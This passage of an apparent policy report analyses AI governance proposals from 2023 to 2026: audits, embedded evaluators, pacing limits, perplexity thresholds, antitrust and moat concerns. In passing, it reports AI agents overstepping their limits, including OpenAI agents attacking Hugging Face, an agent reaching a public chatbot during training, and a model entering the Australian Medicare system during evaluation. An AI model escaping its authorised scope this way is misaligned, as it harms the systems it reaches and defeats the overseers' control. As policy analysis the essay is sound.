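In the revision, Anthropic also gave up part of its promise to limit what it would build, and offered more information about what it was building. Version 3.0, set out in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around roadmaps for the company's safety work and reports on risk. The reviewers praised its provisions for outside review of those reports. Sceptics attribute the same preference for transparency over limits to the 2023 list.

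### What an outside check would add

An auditor with access to a company's records could confirm that the tests described in a system card took place and that the company ran them on the version customers now use. The auditor could then repeat some of the tests and look for results the company left out. Looking for omissions may be the most important check, since a card can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving out a test that went badly.

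Outsiders can currently verify little of this from public documents. Wan and colleagues found that no company released enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests of its safeguards, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen a set of dangerous questions may have learned to refuse those and still answer similar ones. An auditor could check for this by writing new questions.

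The auditor has to be independent as well as competent. Several developers already use outside testers, but the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers can publish freely. Payment alone need not bias the results, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. It is more worrying if the company can replace a tester after a bad report or decide which findings are published. The same concerns apply to the evaluators some companies have discussed letting into their offices.

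Illinois's SB 315 makes such checks mandatory by requiring independent audits. The safety index's experts welcomed this as a way to hold companies to account, but warned that audits would matter only if the state enforced them rigorously and did not let them become a formality.

If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework can pass easily. The reviewers found that companies seldom give numerical thresholds for danger, and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group. An auditor could truthfully report that OpenAI had followed its procedure even if its leaders had overruled the group. A company could also rewrite its framework shortly before the audit. Anthropic could have passed such an audit under its old policy in January 2026 and under its new one in March, although it had dropped an important promise in between.

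Even a demanding audit would resolve only some of a foreign government's questions. It could show that Anthropic had run the biological tests it claimed and had not hidden a failure. Like the companies' tests of each other's models, it would probably not cover a version built for the armed forces. A Chinese official might also doubt an American auditor, much as an American official would doubt a certificate from CAICT.

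The audit would be more useful abroad if the auditor published a short statement naming the model, the tests it had repeated and any results that differed from the company's. Chinese specialists could then compare the statement with the system card and with what they learned from using the model themselves. The federal government could also promise to tell Beijing if the audits stopped or their scope changed. Neither Illinois nor an AI company can make that promise on its behalf.

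## What happens when companies themselves propose limits on development?

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the leading developers would need to coordinate. They suggested that governments could set up a joint project, or that developers could agree to limit how fast capability "at the frontier" grew each year. The workshop's list of CBMs, which OpenAI published ten weeks later, did not include such a limit. The three also expected that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect any developer above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment.

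The essay thanks Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the list. OpenAI's leaders were evidently willing to discuss limits in public, which makes it less likely that the list omitted limits because the company had forbidden the subject. But the limits would not have restricted OpenAI's work in 2023, because they were for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The essay gives no figure for the yearly rate, and it compares the risks of AI at the time to those of other internet technologies. It also says that companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what an agency might one day require, but it does not promise that OpenAI would do so.

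### The proposals of 2026

The next proposals were more specific and came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave the attack as one reason, and warned that in six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities might take over the entire internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He did not want companies to stop training. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work, in three steps:

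1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

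Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. This would be a much weaker limit, because a company can use an unreleased model to build a better one.

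Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and reporting protocols as part of international standards. These proposals are close to traditional confidence-building measures, and Amodei's included the verification that the 2023 list lacked. Neither Altman's nor Amodei's proposals would limit how fast a company could develop its models.

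Both companies went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

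A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that Amodei's would leave decisions to the law and OpenAI's would leave them to an agreement between laboratories.

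| Proposal | Who must comply | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023: a yearly limit on growth | Developers above a threshold | An international agency | No set penalty, but the agency could restrict deployment |
| Amodei, September 2026: embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer, and others if governments require it | The evaluators | Bad publicity, unless a law adds a penalty |
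| Amodei, September 2026: limits on pace | Frontier companies in democracies | Probably the same evaluators | Depends on the agreement or law |
| Amodei at the Security Council | States | Other states | Still open |
| Altman at the Security Council | Presumably companies and governments | Still open | Still open |
| Amodei, November 2026: a federal law | Frontier companies in the United States | Government agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The regulator could block training or release |
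| OpenAI, November 2026: capability thresholds | Laboratories that agree to them | Nobody named | Nothing named |

Only the proposed federal law sets a definite consequence for a company that fails. That consequence is mild compared with the penalties in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced to ban superintelligence. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Casar dismissed Amodei's second essay, saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei agrees that laws are better, but he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

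### How would anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation of a model's IQ. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and has begun to publish its own progress on it despite the commercial sensitivity.

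A model's perplexity score depends on how its developer divides text into pieces. If one developer's model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/3, its perplexity on that word is 3. If another developer's model treats the word as one piece and gives it a probability of 1/9, its perplexity is 9. The first model would appear much better, although both predicted the word equally well, since 1/3 × 1/3 is 1/9. Developers could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit and a common text. The text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

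Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold and still make its model much better at breaking into computers. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculates them with internal code, so for now a foreign government would have to trust its measurements as well as its promise to stay within a limit.

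### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI has stopped work on its most capable models more than once. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, a decision it says came "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

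These pauses are more convincing than an essay, but OpenAI had little choice about some of them. TechCrunch, as relayed by InfoCom, links the September pause to a series of safety incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. A company whose agents keep escaping has to repair its controls whether or not it believes in pacing, and few customers would want a model that ignores its instructions. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop for a fault it has found, but a rival would also want to know whether it will slow down when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

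If its account is accurate, Anthropic was due to start pretraining its next models in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and called it "very substantial" in an industry whose leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its systems for detecting misuse, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

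The slowdown has exceptions. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, and that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Other companies have been less restrained. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call in September, but according to Constantin, the day before the second essay his company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

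Anthropic has also imposed a version of its proposed speed limit on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future ones. Amodei recommends that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same article says METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, if Anthropic used no AI at all during the wait, it would lose about seven days of progress over 14 days, or 30 to 45 days over 60 to 90. The actual losses would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model.

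The present 14-day wait is therefore a small burden, even for a company in a hurry. A 90-day wait would better distinguish restrained developers from racing ones, because a racing developer gains more from putting its newest model to work at once. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may be extended. He has an understandable reason not to adopt 90 days while his competitors have no wait at all, and Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause.

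The delay also came at a delicate time for the finances of Anthropic, which had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had already noted the tension between calling for caution and seeking investors. A delay could reduce revenue, or it could reassure shareholders that the company was avoiding a disaster. The shares rose on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay very expensive. However, the price had been volatile since the listing, and other news may have moved it.

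### Evaluators inside the company, and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators could make such promises easier to check. They could see whether staff waited 14 days, or whether a supposedly small research run was the next model under another name. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank supervisor works for the state and can use its powers, while METR depends on an invitation.

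Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment in October, and METR published its findings in November. That is fast progress for a pledge made in September, and a company might have preferred to keep the finding about faster improvement from competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the pledges excellent but thinks they have fallen somewhat short in practice. The companies have let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Mowshowitz also doubts that audits and risk reports will have "teeth", since a company could follow the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He says, for example, that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

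On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. However, an auditor who visits and reads documents would learn less than an evaluator who works at the company every day, and what an auditor learns will depend heavily on the access each company grants.

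The accord has more signatories than any company's own proposal, and they include Meta, whose chief executive opposes a general slowdown. So many probably signed because its main provisions cover how companies supervise themselves rather than the pace of development. The American government also signed, which might eventually let its officials describe the companies' controls to Beijing with some authority. But they could not promise that the controls would last, because any company can leave without penalty.

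### Are the companies digging a moat?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks AI companies are "asking for barriers to entry" that would shield them from challengers. "That sure sounds like moat digging", he said on 15 September, NDTV Profit reported. He suspects companies of wanting limits because they would gain from them, which is the opposite of the charge that they prefer transparency measures that demand little of them.

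Whether a limit protects the leading company depends on how the limit works. Suppose the leading company's model scores 150 on some agreed scale, a challenger's model scores 130, and each company can add 20 points a year. Without a limit, the challenger stays 20 points behind.

| Rule | Leader after two years | Challenger after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 190 | 170 | 20 |
| Nobody may add more than 10 points a year | 170 | 150 | 20 |
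| Only the leader may add no more than 10 points a year | 170 | 170 | 0 |

A uniform limit preserves the leader's advantage even if the challenger later finds a way to improve faster, while a limit on the leader alone removes that advantage. OpenAI's 2023 proposal applied to growth "at the frontier" and exempted companies and open-source projects below a high threshold, so as written it was closer to a limit on the leader alone than to a uniform limit. Amodei's waiting period also applies only to frontier models. If these exemptions survive, the limits themselves will do little to protect leading companies from competitors.

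Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies can most easily comply with a regime of extensive testing and verification. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of it, while a company with $100 million spends half. The smaller company might be able to train a strong model but not afford to prove that it was safe.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, is meant to avoid this. Its duties depend on what a company's systems can do, and are lightest for companies that only use other firms' AI tools, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says instead that the bill's audits depend on a company's revenue and resources. A small firm with a powerful model would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI if duties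 depend on capability, but may escape it if they depend on revenue, even though its model could be just as dangerous.

Delangue objected at the Security Council that power in the hands of a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. His company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the attack on it by OpenAI's agents gave him a good example. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open Chinese model.

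Rules can also exclude open models without mentioning them. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to be able to suspend their systems, which could include cutting off users. OpenAI can do this on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a strict version of the rule would in practice prohibit publishing weights. There is a genuine safety reason for this, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain from having fewer open competitors.

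Some of Amodei's requests are hard to explain as attempts to shield his company from competition. He opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and says that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An incumbent writing rules for its own benefit would probably ask for a single national standard and protection from liability. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, would override state laws on how developers build models for a three-year period that Congress could renew, according to Saxena.

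### The antitrust problem

Suppose two companies each plan to release a model in January, and both want two more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each would prefer a joint delay. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products, because customers lose the benefit of competition. Regulators would find it hard to distinguish a delay for safety from one that let both companies keep selling old models at high prices.

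Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver for their joint work on safety, and cited cooperation between airlines as a precedent. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing information about dangers, as airlines can do about a faulty engine part, and Amodei meant agreeing on the pace of development, which would be more like airlines agreeing on how many flights to offer.

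A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach it to the annual defence bill, and a person familiar with the matter told NDTV Profit's source that it had been attached. The exemption resembles the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange more than Amodei's second step. As described, it would not allow companies to agree on a waiting period or a yearly limit. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for exemptions.

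Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. This would impose a duty of care without limiting the pace of development. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that such a bill was unlikely to pass because Trump had said that existing powers were enough.

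An agreement with a Chinese developer on the pace of development would be even harder. It could raise the same antitrust objection in the United States, and neither company could commit its government. Limits between rivals therefore have to come from governments. A company can offer evidence that a limit is workable, for instance by showing that it waited 60 days and stayed in business.

### Objections from Meta, Washington and Beijing

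Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the industry does not need a collective slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly thinks that companies will hold back a product until they are confident that the market would welcome it. They are partly right. A company can act alone, since Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. But market pressure applies only to products that customers can buy, and OpenAI's model entered the Australian Medicare system during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards.

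Trump called the fear that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This can be read as a blunter form of the moat argument, since leaders who ask for rules presumably expect to survive them. On 24 September, five days before he signed the accord, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. His administration has accepted voluntary promises from companies and an incident channel with Beijing, but no limit on the pace of development.

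Chinese state media see the proposals as an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times wrote that Amodei's call was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei gave it some grounds for this view by arguing that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and by supporting restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Pakistan, which belongs to a Chinese-led AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

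Ferguson's objection also applies to countries. If the United States leads by 20 points, as in the earlier figures, China has little reason to accept a uniform limit, which would preserve that lead for as long as the agreement lasted. The United States has little reason to accept a limit that applies only to the leader, because China would catch up. A waiting period of equal length in both countries might be easier to negotiate, since it would slow each country's use of AI in research without setting a maximum score. But it would still preserve some of the American lead, especially if export controls stayed in place.

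### Can both criticisms be right?

Critics fault AI companies both for avoiding limits and for seeking them. These criticisms are consistent if companies resist limits that would hurt them and support limits that would hurt their competitors more. For example, a company could serve its own interest by publishing system cards, opposing inspection of its data centres, and asking for a licensing requirement that small firms cannot afford to meet.

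But critics who held both views without further conditions could condemn anything a company did. If Anthropic proposed no limit it would be evading one, and if it proposed one it would be digging a moat. To avoid this, they need to say what an acceptable proposal would look like. Three tests seem fair:

- Does the limit bind its proposer first, at some cost?
- Can outsiders check compliance?
- Can smaller firms meet it, or does it leave them alone until they build something equally dangerous?

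Critics can't easily accuse a company of making promises that demand little of it if it passes the first two tests, or of protecting itself if it passes the first and third.

| Measure | Binds its proposer first? | Can outsiders check? | Can smaller firms meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly growth limit (2023) | No, it concerned future systems | Only if governments created an inspector | Yes, those below the threshold were exempt |
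| Anthropic's six-week delay | Yes | Partly, since a missing model is visible but internal research is not | It asks nothing of them |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, at a low cost | Only evaluators inside the company could | Yes, because it costs time more than money |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, at Anthropic and then OpenAI | Partly, because access is incomplete | With difficulty, unless somebody else pays |
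| OpenAI's capability thresholds (2026) | Not yet, since the first has no agreed level | No, the figures come from internal code | Unclear until there are rules |
| Amodei's proposed law | In part, through voluntary steps | Yes, if agencies have enough staff | It depends on the threshold Congress sets |

Anthropic's measures do best on the first test, but none passes all three easily. The 14-day wait comes closest, and would pass if Anthropic lengthened it and METR publicly confirmed each wait. OpenAI's thresholds could also improve quickly if an outside laboratory calculated the perplexity of every developer's models on the same hidden text.

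Even a measure that passed all three would not satisfy a foreign government unless it covered every developer in the country, which no company can arrange. But companies can make their own government's task easier by saying in advance what would end a delay. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January unless it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic published its standard for that progress and METR reported whether the company had met it, officials in Beijing could tell a safety delay from an ordinary product delay.
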